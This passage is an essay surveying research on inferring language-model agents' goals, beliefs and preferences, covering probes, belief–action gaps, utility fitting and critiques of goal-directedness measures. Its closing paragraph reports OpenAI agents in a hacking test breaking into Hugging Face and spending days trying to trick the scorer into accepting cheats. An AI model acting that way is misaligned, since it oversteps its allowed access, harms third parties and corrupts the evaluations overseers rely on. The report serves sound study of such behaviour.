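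A probe can decode information from activations that the model doesn't use to choose its moves. To test whether the model used it, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the text positions where the probes had read the map of the grid, didn't affect the model's behaviour. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either where the text described the grid or just before the model gave its action.

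After the model reasoned, the probes' accuracy on the map fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy on the model's first move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Information about the surroundings apparently becomes harder to read as the model chooses a move.

### From belief to action

An agent with the right goal and the right map can still choose a move that fits neither. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in the same model. They used 200 trajectories, with 3,194 decisions, on one 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door.

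They estimated the model's beliefs about its situation with probes, and the value it placed on each state with inverse reinforcement learning. The *belief–action gap* is the expected value of the best move, according to those beliefs and values, minus that of the move the model makes. Suppose the decoded beliefs give an 80% chance that the key is to the left and 20% that it is to the right, and that moving towards the key is worth 1. Going left has an expected value of 0.8 and going right 0.2, so if the model goes right, its gap is 0.6. If it had known for certain where the key was, it could have raised its expected value by another 0.2, from 0.8 to 1.

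| Average per decision | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

For the first column, Okcu and colleagues made the model choose a move without reasoning. Reasoning brought its moves closer to those implied by the decoded beliefs and values, even though the decoded beliefs became less precise. The probe's top prediction of the model's location was exactly right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards.

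The numbers depend heavily on the estimated values, which predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards in held-out situations. Guessing among four moves would get 25%. When a value function barely predicts actions, a gap between it and an action may be an error in the value function. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so part of the improvement after reasoning could come from a better fit.

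Some of their other evidence doesn't depend on the estimated values. In three cases, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked a certain direction and then moved in that direction. They also interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether any of its six answers about the current situation was correct. So the model usually changed its preferred move without a detectable change in its beliefs about the situation.

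The model's written reasoning strongly affected which move it preferred. Okcu and colleagues combined the description of one situation with the start of the model's reasoning from another. The model then gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that belonged to the transplanted reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen in the described situation. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice switched its preference every time when the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. Pushing the model's activations towards a particular move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same as pushing them in a random direction.

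If one sentence can redirect a language model agent, its current goal may depend on what it has just written as much as on anything lasting in the model. That makes it hard to say whose goal an observer is inferring, and a goal inferred from one run may not carry over to the next.

Researchers can check estimates of an agent's beliefs and goals against known answers in a simulation, but they can't do this for a language model. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of pedestrians who each walked to one of 24 places, for example to eat or attend a class. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences and might wrongly believe that some places were closed. The researchers used the true answers to train a neural network to infer preferences, beliefs and destinations from past and current paths.

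They compared it with a Bayesian inverse planner that had a good model of how the pedestrians moved:

| Share of the current path seen | Neural network | Inverse planner |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| 60% | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| 100% | 55.6% | 93.1% |

The figures measure how often each method named the right destination. A random guess would be right about 4% of the time. The network was slightly more accurate midway through the walk, when knowing a pedestrian's habits helps most. Once the whole path was visible, the planner was far more accurate, partly because the network averaged over the path, which weakened the evidence of where the path ended. It did about as well on new pedestrians as on familiar ones.

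Beliefs were much harder to infer than destinations. For places that a pedestrian wrongly believed closed, the network had an F₁ score of only 33%. Removing its belief component changed its accuracy on destinations by less than one percentage point. The component did let Doering and colleagues test how changing the inferred beliefs would change the prediction. When they marked a pedestrian's destination as closed in those beliefs, the network correctly lowered the probability of that destination. But these pedestrians took nearly the shortest path to a single goal, and the network had trained on their actual beliefs. A method that struggles to find false beliefs under those conditions will probably do worse with language models.

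### Asking a model what it prefers

Observers can also ask a language model to choose between outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a single utility function can explain a model's choices across many scenarios. It finds that more capable models make more coherent choices, and interprets this to mean that models develop value systems that developers never explicitly programmed.

The coherence seems real. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models and with outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic, compared with 50% for guessing.

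But a goal is something an agent acts to bring about, and a model can choose between two descriptions without doing anything to bring either about. The paper then uses the fitted rankings in behavioural experiments, and its subtitle describes the result as a "utility-behavior gap". Similarly, if a person always says she prefers libraries but only ever goes to the café, her answers may reflect her ideals, but we would still expect to find her at the café.

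The order of the options in a question can also create an apparent preference. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), the small model Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option. If coffee always came before tea, an observer would conclude that this model strongly preferred coffee. Asking each question in both orders would reveal the bias, since the model would then choose coffee exactly half the time. Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker form of this bias, and GPT-4o had little or none, so the problem mainly affects results from small models.

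The same paper describes a problem that reversing the order wouldn't reveal. When the researchers told Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer as a student looking for the most budget-friendly choice, price alone predicted its answers perfectly. Its choices were coherent because it was following an instruction. A utility function fitted to those choices would describe the student the model was playing, and a different prompt might produce a different function.

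### Objections to behavioural tests

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections use variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse:

- There is no cheese in the maze, so a mouse looking for cheese can do no better than one wandering at random.
- A stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so it does as well as any stone could at getting cheese.
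- A black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

MEG handles these cases better than it might appear to. If no available action changes the utility, step 1 of the calculation produces only the random policy, and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. But if MEG measures evidence, zero is the right answer, because we can't learn whether a mouse likes cheese by watching it in a maze without any. Their argument about the black hole, that the answer depends on how we describe the situation, is stronger. An observer who recorded the mouse's route as well as its fate might find plenty of evidence for a goal.

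The problem of *granularity* is harder to solve. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger. It may also want to stop another mouse from getting the cheese. We can take any goal and add one more condition that the agent's behaviour has so far always met. Offering the mouse bread would rule out some of these goals, just as spoiled milk showed that Millie didn't want just any milk. But there is always another condition to test, and the observer can only test the conditions they think of.

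Goals are also harder to infer when an agent interacts with other agents. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that can smell the cheese and see each other move. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To infer the first mouse's goal, we need to know what it expects the second to do, which depends on what the second expects of the first. This calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. The limitation is more serious for language model agents than for a single agent moving around an empty grid, because language model agents often work with people and other agents.

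They argue that looking inside the agent doesn't remove these difficulties, because different internal mechanisms can pursue the same goal and part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against probes in general, since Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough goal location from activations, which are much easier to interpret than raw weights. But to probe for the goal's location, a researcher must already know what the goal is.

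Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a modelling framework fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, since they say that MEG depends on the chosen variables. Two observers who choose the same variables and see the same behaviour will still get the same score, and that score indicates which utility functions help with prediction. But they can't prove from behaviour that they chose the right variables. Even if they did, Bellot, Richens and Everitt's bounds limit how well they can predict the agent in new environments.

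Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching groups of agents in realistic simulations for patterns such as persistence, instead of first deciding what each agent wants. This could reveal dangerous behaviour that nobody had thought to list as a goal. They acknowledge that people's uses of these agents keep changing, so a simulation that is realistic now may not stay so. Applying the results elsewhere also requires assuming that something about the agents will stay the same, and a goal is one of the more useful candidates.

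In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They might have done this either to steal the test's answers or to get the test's scorer to accept cheating. Greenblatt (2026), who worked with the AI evaluation organisation METR on its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that the agents found a way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, so they probably had little need for the answers.
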